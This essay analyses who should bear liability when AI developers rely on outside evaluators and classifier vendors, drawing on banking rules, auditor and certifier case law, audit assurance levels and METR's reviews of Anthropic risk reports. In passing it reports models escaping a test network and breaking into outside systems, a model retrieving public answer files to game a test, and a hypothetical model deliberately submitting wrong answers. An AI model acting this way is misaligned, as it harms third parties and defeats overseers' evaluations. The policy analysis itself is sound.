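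The comparison to a phone company is weaker where a developer can see and stop misuse. Phone companies don't normally listen to calls, but many AI developers already screen requests with classifiers, and their models write the answers. Ball also acknowledges that many industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in the economy.

Supporters also expect legal certainty to persuade developers to opt in. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies opting in to earn a trusted signal and "the legal clarity that comes with it". Protection could ease developers' fear that plaintiffs will use an evaluator's findings against them. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* gave qualified support to an early version of the bill from a free-market position, partly because the bill would make the rules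 more predictable.

Developers may have enough other reasons to accept audits. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded a nonprofit that calls for independent audits of the most advanced models. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), he suggests that large business customers might demand audits before buying a model, and the article names insurers and investors as other possible sources of pressure. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers already have a duty of care to disclose their safety practices to an independent auditor.

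Another argument for protection is fairness. Ball's verifiers would hold developers to a heightened standard of care, and a developer that did everything a competent verifier asked would seem to have little more it could do. This argument is persuasive when the verifier knows roughly as much as the developer. But a developer can answer every question truthfully and still know about a danger that nobody raised. An outsider might never have thought to ask about Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5, for example. Ball would remove protection for deceit, but it is unclear whether silence would count as deceit.

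### How the conditions compare with the US bank rule

US bank regulators excuse a bank for another institution's faulty identity check if it was reasonable for the bank to rely on that check, the other institution is regulated, and the bank has the required contract and annual certificate. Ball's safe harbour is similar, but its conditions are looser in some respects.

A bank must show that it was reasonable to rely on the other institution, but Ball proposes no separate test of whether a developer was right to trust its verifier. Gross negligence is much more serious than acting unreasonably, so a developer might keep its protection even if it overlooked signs that the verifier's tests were poor.

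Both arrangements require someone to supervise the delegate. But a bank regulator can penalise an institution for neglecting its own program, while the main sanction for Ball's commission would be to revoke a licence. The commission would therefore have no obvious response to a mistake too small to justify closing a verifier's business.

Under the bank rule, the institution that checks a bank's customer certifies each year that it has implemented its own program and will perform the agreed checks. In Ball's scheme, the verifier audits the developer each year and certifies the developer's conduct. To match the bank rule, the verifier would also have to certify its own work, for example by confirming that qualified staff had run every test it promised.

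The two kinds of protection also apply against different parties. The bank rule protects a bank from its regulator's penalties but leaves an injured person's claim intact. Ball would keep statutory penalties and block the injured person's claim. Connecticut likewise allows the certificate in private lawsuits but not in state enforcement. Banking law is therefore a better precedent for excusing a developer from fines than from damages.

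### Shopping for a lenient verifier

If every certificate brings the same protection, a developer has a reason to choose the least demanding verifier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a race to the bottom in which verifiers lower their standards to win clients. It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a verifier.

Weil prefers compulsory insurance because he objects to evaluators that developers choose and pay. The same objection applies to licensed verifiers. In his essay, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, he says the case for verifiers rests on their closeness to the technology and on competition between them, but they would be competing for the developers' business.

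Ball anticipated the problem and answers it with collective punishment. Suppose Alder and a rival both choose the most lenient verifier, and the rival's model causes a disaster. The commission can revoke the verifier's licence, and Alder then loses its protection too. Alder therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier known to be lax.

The threat of revoking a verifier's licence works best when there are many verifiers. In 2025, Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify in California. If two verifiers had certified all the major developers, revoking one licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong, so a commission would hesitate to do it. Ball calls the mechanism blunt and intends it for serious misconduct, so it would do little about a verifier that was only slightly too lenient.

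California's new law lets a verifier charge a market rate to the company it assesses but forbids payment that depends on the result. This prevents the most obvious form of bribery, but a verifier that gives a client a failing assessment may still lose the next contract. Ball suggests that verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and that the law limit how many staff come from the industry. Those rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the assessed company would still pay the verifier.

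Fathom says it modelled the system on fields such as financial auditing and product safety certification, where private reviewers are well established. Auditors and certifiers have had serious failures, though. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act point out in Fortune (2026) that Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. But unlike Boeing, which can't switch to a more lenient aviation regulator, a developer could change verifiers.

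A government could assign verifiers instead of letting developers choose them. That would largely stop developers from shopping for lenient verifiers, but it would also weaken the competition on cost and efficiency that Hadfield and Clark wanted. Legislators would have to decide whether they value that competition more than the verifiers' independence.

### Injured people without a claim

Ball argues that lawsuits are already a poor way to compensate victims. By his account, victims receive only about 50% of the money awarded in US tort cases, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration, while the federal program for vaccine injuries delivers an estimated 85% to victims.

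But the vaccine program has a fund for injured people, and Ball's safe harbour does not. Out of $1 million, victims would receive about $500,000 through the courts and $850,000 through a program like the one for vaccines. Under the safe harbour, they would get nothing from a protected developer. They could still sue whoever misused the model, if they could find that person and he or she had money. A fund financed by certified developers would answer the objection better.

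The Consumer Attorneys of California told the legislature that courts can already take good standards into account, since a developer can argue that following a verifier's sound standards showed reasonable care. The group also argued that victims should not lose a claim because a verifier's standards were inadequate. California's final law is close to this position. It removes most of the objection about compensation but gives developers much less of the certainty that supporters wanted.

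### Certificates for models that keep changing

Ball would have verifiers certify companies rather than individual models, partly because developers update their models almost every week and a certificate for a single model could soon be out of date. But a verifier that approved a developer's procedures in January may not have examined the model that hurts someone in October. The developer would keep its safe harbour for that model unless its conduct was bad enough to forfeit it.

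Connecticut's verifiers assess models, so they need procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change to its training data, its intended purpose or the setting in which people use it. They must also be able to suspend its certificate if necessary. Someone has to decide which changes are material, and the developer will usually know about a change first. The rule will work only if developers report changes promptly or verifiers monitor models between assessments.

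### Whether the developers would have been protected in the Irregular case

Ball's safe harbour would not have protected Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI from claims by the organisations their models attacked during Irregular's tests, because no customer had misused the models. The developers had commissioned the tests, and the models left the simulation on their own. A developer might argue that Irregular was using the model, but Irregular was doing the work it was hired for. Ball had written in 2025 that few would dispute OpenAI's potential liability if one of its models escaped from a secure test environment and started defrauding people.

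The original SB 813 might have protected some of the companies. Its defence was not limited to misuse, but it applied only to certified models, and a model in pre-release testing would probably not have been certified. However, Irregular usually tested at least one other model for comparison, which might already have been released and certified. If that certified model had damaged a stranger's property, both its developer and Irregular could have used the defence, even though neither had checked the network connection. The defence covered claims for property damage and personal injury, so the companies might have had to argue about whether it applied to a break-in that only copied data.

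The presumption in the May 2025 version would probably have made little difference, because a hacked organisation could have rebutted it with Anthropic's published admission that it had not verified its prompt's claim that Claude was offline. In Connecticut, a developer could use a certificate only if the verifier's approved scope included this kind of harm, and a court could still find the developer careless.

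A verifier might have done more good by inspecting Irregular than by certifying the developers. The original SB 813 required verifiers to certify that "security vendors" took heightened care, a term that included outside firms that developers hire to attack their models in tests. A verifier that took this duty seriously could have examined Irregular's network and found the open connection. The Judiciary Committee's amendments then limited certification to models and applications. The January 2026 version again made verifiers responsible for the care that security vendors take, but the law that Newsom signed does not mention them.

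## The case for making evaluators and vendors liable for their own errors

Another approach would make outside evaluators and classifier vendors pay for harm caused by their own mistakes. The developer would still be responsible for its own choices, such as releasing a model after a bad test result.

Courts have faced similar questions about auditors, credit rating agencies and product certifiers. Judges have generally been reluctant to let investors sue an auditor they never hired. But France's highest civil court has confirmed that a certifier can be liable to women who received fraudulent breast implants.

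### Why a paid checker may be careless

A gatekeeper is a party whose approval others rely on, such as an auditor. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should impose liability on people who might have been able to prevent misconduct but were not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, uses the word more narrowly, for intermediaries who put their reputation behind information that investors need.

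Gatekeeper liability makes the most sense when the checker can prevent harm with little effort or expense. An auditor who refuses to sign a false balance sheet can stop a fraud before anyone lends money based on it. An AI evaluator rarely has that much power, since a developer can usually release a model without its approval, but a clear warning may still change the developer's mind.

A gatekeeper may have little reason to object if its client pays the fees and strangers suffer the loss. Frank Partnoy (2004) argued in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* that reputation is an asset like any other, and that a rational firm will use it up when doing so is profitable. He was responding to the view, once held by many scholars, that concern for its reputation would keep a gatekeeper honest.

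Suppose the evaluator Birch earns $2 million a year from the developer Alder and would lose the contract if it reported a serious problem. Birch thinks that staying quiet carries a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost it $20 million in future business. The average cost of staying quiet is then $1 million, less than the $2 million a year Birch would lose by reporting. If Birch also had to pay $40 million in damages after a scandal, that average cost would rise to $3 million, and Birch would do better to report the problem.

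Stock analysts at investment banks had a similar conflict, because their employers wanted business from the companies the analysts covered. According to a CFA Institute publication, Coffee noted that the analysts' ratio of buy to sell recommendations rose from 6:1 to 100:1 between 1991 and 2000. The stock market was booming, so the conflict may not explain all of the increase.

Liability is not the only possible response. In a later paper on auditing, Coffee warned that reformers would achieve little unless they dealt with agency costs, which arise when managers pursue their own interests at shareholders' expense. Managers may, for example, prefer an auditor who asks few questions.

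### Auditors and the investors who relied on them

In 1924 a New York rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., needed loans. Its auditors certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of about $1.07 million and gave the company 32 numbered copies to show to banks and others. The company was actually insolvent, and an employee had entered about $707,000 of fictitious sales in the ledger. A lender called Ultramares relied on one of the copies, lost money when Stern went bankrupt, and sued the auditors. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

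In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Chief Judge Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit careless, since the seventeen invoices for the fictitious sales lacked shipping numbers and had other obvious irregularities. But he held that the auditors owed the lender no duty of care. Otherwise, he wrote, one slip might make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

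Cardozo contrasted the auditors with public weighers who had certified the weight of a shipment of beans. The weighers were liable for an error in their certificate because they knew that a particular buyer would pay according to it. Stern's auditors knew only that somebody would probably rely on their work.

Cardozo still ordered a new trial on the fraud claim against the auditors. They had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the company's books, and a jury might find that they had never checked. Someone who claims knowledge they don't have can be liable for deceit even if they believe the statement. Gross negligence can also be evidence that an auditor did not genuinely believe its own opinion.

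American states later disagreed about how far to follow Cardozo, and some let any foreseeable user of an audit sue. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Company* (1992), a case about investors in a failed computer maker, the Supreme Court of California held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Other people can sue over careless false statements in the audit report only if the auditor meant to influence them in a particular kind of transaction.

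English law has a similar limit, which the House of Lords set in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo took over an electrical company, Fidelity, after reading its audited accounts. The accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. Caparo already owned some shares when it bought the rest, so it sued both as a shareholder and as an investor.

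The judges rejected both claims. An adviser is liable for this kind of financial loss only if it knew who would receive its statement and for what specific purpose, and the recipient relied on it. Parliament required audits to let shareholders supervise the company together at the general meeting, not to help one of them decide whether to buy more shares.

### Credit rating agencies before and after 2008

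Companies that sell bonds usually pay a credit rating agency to assess how likely they are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top rating to thousands of securities backed by risky US mortgages. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

Credit rating agencies had unusually strong legal protection in the US. Courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment, and an SEC rule exempted the agencies from the liability that auditors face for false statements in public offering documents.

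Congress repealed that exemption in July 2010, making the rating agencies liable in principle. Within days, the agencies avoided much of the risk by refusing to let issuers put ratings in the documents. SEC rules required ratings for certain asset-backed bonds, so those issuers couldn't sell to the public. SEC staff quickly said they would not recommend enforcement action against issuers that left the ratings out, and later extended this relief indefinitely.

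Governments and investors had more success with lawsuits over the old ratings. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department and a group of states, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay almost $864 million. In 2014, an Australian appeal court held Standard & Poor's liable to local councils that had lost money on notes it had given its top rating. Since 2013, EU law has let investors sue a rating agency that breaks certain rules, but only if it acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

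### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Under EU law, the maker of a high-risk medical device could choose a notified body, a certifier designated by a national government, to assess its quality system. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

The fraud was discovered in 2010. Because PIP became insolvent, many patients sought compensation from TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had her implants removed, sued TÜV in Germany for €40,000. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV had visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice. It had never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

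The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of a certifier, known as a notified body. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine records. But it had a "duty to be alert", so if it saw evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to find out whether the certificate should stand.

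As the law firm Bristows explained, the court also found that the medical devices directive did not itself give patients a direct claim, so compensation depended on national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year, but in a 2020 case it accepted that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients.

French judges disagreed for a decade about whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon held TÜV and its French sister company liable in 2013, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). TÜV had to pay about 1,700 women €3,400 each while the case continued, or €5.8 million in total, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable.

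The Cour de cassation (2023) finally confirmed that TÜV was at fault. PIP's accounts, to which TÜV's auditors had access, showed that it had bought too little approved gel to make its implants, and none in 2004. The auditors had noticed serious, recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, but played these down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The court also criticised the auditors' growing closeness to PIP.

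Women could claim for anxiety even if their implants had not ruptured, and patients and distributors outside the EU could claim too. The court sent part of the litigation back because lower courts had contradicted themselves about when TÜV should have discovered the fraud. One had chosen September 2006, even though it had found that the missing purchases were visible in the accounts before then.

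TÜV had maintained that the fraud was undetectable. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a lawyer for the victims said in 2018 that TÜV could owe €6 billion, assuming €15,000 for each of 400,000 women. That was a claimant's estimate, not an award, but it shows how far a certifier's liability can exceed its fees when one product reaches hundreds of thousands of people.

### Which errors would support a claim

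An evaluator that misses a danger is in much the same position as an auditor that misses a fraud. The developer can sue for breach of contract, subject to any liability cap. A hospital group might have a claim if the evaluator prepared a report specifically to help it choose a medical chatbot. But an investor who read the same report on the evaluator's website would probably lose under both *Ultramares* and *Caparo*.

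People who suffer physical injury have a better chance of holding an evaluator liable, because the auditing cases concern lost money. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. A California appeal court reached a similar result in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), in which a woman slipped in shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. Someone harmed by a chatbot could cite these cases against an evaluator that had publicly vouched for it. The claim would be weaker if the evaluator had only sent the developer test scores.

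The injured person would also have to show that a better test would have prevented the injury. If Birch missed a danger that Alder already knew about, Alder would probably have released the chatbot even if Birch had reported it.

The case for liability is much stronger when a test itself causes harm, as when models escaped from Irregular's network, than when an evaluator only gives a mistaken opinion. Even in *Ultramares*, Cardozo accepted that someone who sets a dangerous physical force in motion has a duty "to keep it within bounds". An AI agent that breaks into computers can damage a stranger's property without anyone relying on a report, though it is not a physical force in the ordinary sense. The victims are also easier to identify than the readers of a balance sheet, but they may struggle to recover purely financial losses.

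A classifier vendor's claim about accuracy may be a statement of fact. If a vendor, Ivy, tells a developer, Hazel, that its classifier caught 95% of dangerous requests in a test that Ivy never ran, Hazel can accuse Ivy of deceit. If Ivy says only that it considers the classifier suitable for most chatbots, that is closer to an opinion. For an honest mistake, Hazel would usually depend on what the contract promises, and many vendors disclaim almost everything.

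An injured user must also show that the shortfall caused the particular miss that led to the injury. Suppose Ivy promised to catch 95% of dangerous requests but catches only 88%. It then misses 120 of every 1,000 such requests instead of the promised 50. If a classifier as good as promised would have missed only requests that Ivy's also misses, the shortfall accounts for 70 of the 120 misses, or 58%. A court that asks whether the shortfall more likely than not caused the injury could find for the user. But if Ivy's classifier catches 92%, the shortfall accounts for only 30 of 80 misses, or 38%, and the user might lose. On statistics alone, the user can meet that test only if the classifier misses more than twice as many dangerous requests as promised.

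| Error | Who has the best claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A careless test misses a danger | The developer, or a known recipient of the report | Showing that a competent test would have changed the outcome |
| A test causes harm | Whoever was harmed | Recovering purely financial losses |
| A classifier falls short of its stated accuracy | The developer that bought it | Disclaimers, and linking the shortfall to a particular miss |

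### What a careful evaluator should find

To call an evaluator careless, a court needs some idea of what a careful one would have done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how thoroughly an auditor has examined a developer and what the auditor could still have missed.

| Level | Time and access | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
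|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through an interface and some internal information | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to the main systems, internal records and staff | Problems outside the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to the models and power to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
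| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels could help a court decide what to expect of an auditor. An AAL-1 auditor should find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, so missing one would be some evidence of carelessness. Blaming the same auditor for failing to discover a secret training run would be unfair, because AAL-1 auditors mostly accept what the company tells them.

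However, an auditor should not go on trusting a client after seeing signs that something is wrong. TÜV had no general duty to inspect PIP's records, but it had to react to warning signs. Stern's auditors said they had checked about 200 invoices chosen at random. Cardozo thought that was probably enough for ordinary entries, but not for a large sum that an employee had added by hand. Suppose Alder tells Birch that its model is poor at hacking, and Birch sees transcripts in which the model solves a problem and then deliberately submits a wrong answer. Even in a three-week AAL-1 audit, Birch should investigate or at least report what it saw.

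Most outside testing falls short of these standards. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Assessments were usually one-off, and evaluators worked under confidential contracts whose terms varied by client. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become practical in the first half of 2026 and considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

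Because developers keep changing their models, an evaluator should also state exactly which version and settings it tested. It would then have a good defence if the harm came from a later change.

The levels are presented as preliminary and were not written as a legal test. They are also little help when a test causes harm, because they describe how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusions, not whether the auditor's network is sealed. The practices Anthropic published after the Irregular incidents are a better starting point for those cases.

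### Whether liability would drive evaluators away

There are few qualified evaluators, and some are small nonprofits. If an AAL-1 audit earns $400,000 and a missed danger could cause $40 million in damage, the evaluator risks 100 times its fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors with limited funds may sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, which most need independent testing.

The House of Lords had the same concern in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995). A surveyor had allowed a damaged ship to continue its voyage after temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo. The judges held that the surveyor's employer, a nonprofit society that inspects ships, owed the cargo owners no duty of care. Lord Steyn thought liability might make such societies unwilling to survey the ships that most urgently needed inspection.

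The rating agencies' refusal in 2010 is stronger evidence, because it shows what checkers did when their liability increased. But the agencies had only a few large competitors, and regulators had made ratings compulsory, so they could refuse without losing much business. An evaluator that depends on two or three developers would find it harder to impose its terms.

Auditing shows how few firms may remain when clients want a large, well-known name. Four firms dominate the audits of big companies. There were five until 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, mainly because of a criminal prosecution rather than investor lawsuits. Partnoy notes that the same firms had led the market for decades. He also thinks some concentration is unavoidable, since a gatekeeper's guarantee means little unless the gatekeeper has substantial assets to lose.

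Liability is harder to enforce when a market has few firms. Once only four are left, a government may hesitate to let a lawsuit destroy another. There are already so few AI evaluators that losing one could delay testing at several developers.

Liability can also make reports more guarded. In 2002 a Scottish judge refused to dismiss a bank's claim against the auditors of a company it had lent to. The accountants' professional body in England then recommended that auditors add a paragraph denying responsibility to anyone but the shareholders. Such paragraphs became common in UK audit reports, and they protect the auditor without adding information about the company.

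Some caution from evaluators would be useful, though. A statement like "We tested this version for three weeks and did not try to retrain it" helps a reader judge how far to trust the result. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state its assumptions and the conditions under which its conclusions hold. A court could encourage this by protecting evaluators that clearly describe what they did not test and giving little weight to general disclaimers.

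Certifiers also appear able to operate with some liability. The EU directive that applied to TÜV required notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state took on the risk or did the inspections itself, and dozens of certifiers operated under that rule. But a policy worth a few million euros would have paid only a small fraction of the sum that the PIP victims' lawyer had in mind.

### Protecting researchers who act in good faith

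An evaluator may worry as much about the developer as about third parties. The developer might sue if a critical report lowers its share price. Developers can also suspend the accounts of researchers who break their terms of service, even if those researchers are looking for dangerous behaviour to report.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour for honest testing that would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Researchers would have to follow disclosed rules, report problems responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. If challenged, they would need to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection now by publishing what tests they permit and promising not to retaliate.

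Security researchers already have some comparable protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy binds federal prosecutors but doesn't prevent private companies from suing.

A safe harbour can protect an evaluator from the developer's claims without affecting the rights of third parties who are injured. Alder can permit Birch to attack Alder's own systems, but not a clinic's. If a law also protected Birch from the clinic's claims, and protected Alder because it had used an approved evaluator, the clinic would have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues call this a liability gap and say that any safe harbour should avoid it. Their contributors include Ball and Weil, who disagree about how much protection developers should get, and the paper does not imply that every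 contributor endorses every recommendation.

### Limited forms of liability

Legislators could make evaluators liable only for gross negligence, as the EU did with rating agencies. An evaluator that never checked whether its test network was cut off from the internet might well be grossly negligent, but one that checked nine routes and overlooked a tenth probably would not be. This rule would protect evaluators that make honest mistakes in a field without settled methods, but it would leave victims of ordinary carelessness dependent on the developer for compensation.

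Another option is to cap liability, as Coffee proposed, by making gatekeepers strictly liable up to a multiple of the highest annual revenue they had recently received from the client. If Birch's best year with Alder brought in $600,000 and the multiple was ten, Birch would pay at most $6 million. The cap rises as Birch earns more from Alder, which partly offsets the temptation to please a valuable client. An evaluator that worked for free would have a cap of zero, so lawmakers would need to set a minimum if they wanted nonprofits to be liable.

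The size of the cap affects how careful an evaluator will be. Suppose a more thorough test costs Birch an extra $80,000 and reduces the chance of missing a very costly danger from 3% to 1%. With a $6 million cap, the better test saves Birch an average of $120,000 in damages, so it is worth running. With a $1 million cap, it saves an average of only $20,000, so running it would lose Birch $60,000 on average.

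Partnoy would instead make the gatekeeper pay a percentage of the client's liability. At 5%, Birch would owe $20 million if Alder owed $400 million. Birch could publicly offer more than the legal minimum to show confidence in its work, which might help a new firm compete with established ones. Coffee doubted that the four large audit firms would offer much more than the minimum. He also thought a percentage would be more likely than his cap to bankrupt a gatekeeper.

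Both prefer strict liability because it avoids the expense of arguing in court about whether a gatekeeper was careful enough. That is attractive in AI, where experts may disagree about what a careful test involves. But strict liability would also hold an evaluator liable for dangers that no available test could have found, which is a poor fit for a three-week AAL-1 audit.

Under German rules adopted in 2021, after the accounting fraud at the payments company Wirecard, an auditor owes a listed client at most €16 million for ordinary negligence, but its liability for gross negligence is unlimited. A similar rule for AI evaluators would need a much lower cap, and it would have to cover third parties as well as clients to help the people a test harms.

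Legislators could also require evaluators and vendors to report their errors. A notified body that suspended a medical device's certificate had to tell the national authority, which informed other EU countries. Cardozo described a comparable duty in a case where a railway told an importer the wrong location for its goods, so the insurance did not apply. The railway's relationship with the importer gave it a continuing duty to correct the mistake.

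An AI evaluator with such a duty would have to warn every client that had used a faulty test environment, and any outside victims it could identify. A vendor would have to tell its customers when it discovered that a classifier was less accurate than advertised. Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that inspects US accounting firms. The new body could fine an evaluator or revoke its accreditation.

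Reporting an error costs much less than paying for a disaster, so even a small nonprofit could comply. But an evaluator that only has to report the errors it knows about has some reason not to look for them. The duty would therefore have to include regular searches of old transcripts, like the one that uncovered Anthropic's incidents.

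## What decides between the three views

Developers could bear full responsibility, earn protection by using an approved evaluator, or share liability with evaluators and vendors that make mistakes. The best arrangement depends partly on facts. A safe harbour modelled on the US bank rule makes sense only if testing an AI model is similar enough to identifying a bank customer. Making evaluators liable is useful if they can prevent failures that developers would miss and victims can prove the evaluator's mistake and collect damages.

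### Whether an AI check resembles a customer check

The closest comparison is with a bank that relies on another bank's identity check.

| | Customer check by another bank | Outside check of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone supervise the delegate? | Yes, and it has its own legal duty to identify customers | Usually not, though some states are setting up licensing |
| Is there a known right answer? | Usually | For some tasks, such as sealing a network, but not for a model's overall risk |
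| Does the relying party get the records? | Yes, the key facts at once and the documents on request | A developer often does, but the public sees only what the developer allows |
| How large can one failure be? | Limited by what the customer can do before the bank closes the account | From a few days of staff time to a catastrophe |
| Can one error reach several firms? | Yes | Yes, and few evaluators are available |

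Supervision is the largest gap. A US bank that relies on another institution's check can be excused partly because a regulator can punish that institution for carelessness. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the lab, and said there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites experts who fear that, without standards or legislation, developers could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

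An evaluator that no public body supervises is more like a contractor hired by a bank to inspect passports, and the EU, the UK and the US hold banks responsible for such contractors. The comparison therefore supports holding developers responsible on this point. It would support a safe harbour only if a public body licensed evaluators and could penalise them for poor work. California and Connecticut have begun to set up the licensing part of such a system.

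The comparison is better for checks that have a definite answer. A test network either has a route to the internet or it doesn't, just as a customer's passport is either genuine or forged. An investigator can establish the truth later and ask whether a careful person would have noticed. Nobody can establish in the same way whether a model might one day try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

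Even a test with an answer key can produce a misleading score. In August 2026 the American firm Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The test machine could reach only a short list of websites, but the list included GitHub, where the test's files were public. According to ComplexDiscovery, the model downloaded them and read the answers. A developer that relied on the resulting score would have misjudged how well the model could do without the answers.

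Developers can have better access to records than banks do. Anthropic had transcripts of its models' runs in Irregular's environment months before it noticed the break-ins, but the quantity made them hard to review. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, it first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. A bank, by contrast, can check a customer's passport on file in a minute. A rule that excused developers for obtaining an evaluator's records would achieve little unless it also required them to search those records.

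The comparison is weaker still because the possible loss is larger and can be harder to reverse. A bank that discovers a false identity can freeze the account, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't get them back. To avoid duplicate checks, legislators could accept that banks would occasionally miss a false identity. They would need more confidence in an outside evaluator before accepting the same tradeoff for a test meant to rule out a catastrophe.

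Banks can also share a bad source of information, so one error can spread in banking as it can in AI testing. But four leading developers had used the same evaluator with the same fault. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have discussed barring people who work inside one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets and might stop a mistake from spreading, but it would also reduce the already small supply of evaluators and make each one more dependent on a single client.

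A regulator could gather evidence on which AI checks are ready for a bank-style rule by having two evaluators assess the same model separately and comparing their results. If the evaluators almost always agreed, a court could reasonably expect a competent evaluator to reach the same result, and a certificate would be meaningful. If they often disagreed, a certificate might reflect little more than the choice of evaluator.

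### How far METR could verify Anthropic's claims

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give the best picture so far of what an outsider can confirm. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July. It based this conclusion on three separate claims: its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could hide, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and it could probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

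Three METR researchers reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that such methods would detect a higher risk.

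The researchers described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test the reasoning but not most of the facts. When Anthropic wrote its previous risk report in February, it did not know that its biology classifiers were missing from the contractors' platforms. A reviewer who had only that report could not have known either, and it would be unfair to blame the reviewer for the omission.

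Seeing the internal version still helped Jurkovic and colleagues. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions.

METR's earlier review of a different claim shows how a sound conclusion can rest on poor evidence. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the survey's size and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no.

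METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A regulator could fault Anthropic for the weak analysis, but nobody could claim damages for it, because the conclusion was correct and so had not hurt anyone.

METR gained employee-like access in October, as described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and used it to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by then.

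More access did not remove the need for judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. Readers can't easily form their own view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its overall conclusions freely and disclose how far they depended on redacted material.

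Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering" for drawing public conclusions from private facts, but does not mean it as a criticism. The practice may be the only way to tell the public anything about a company's secrets. But if such a conclusion proved wrong, an injured person would need the private facts to show that the evaluator had been careless.

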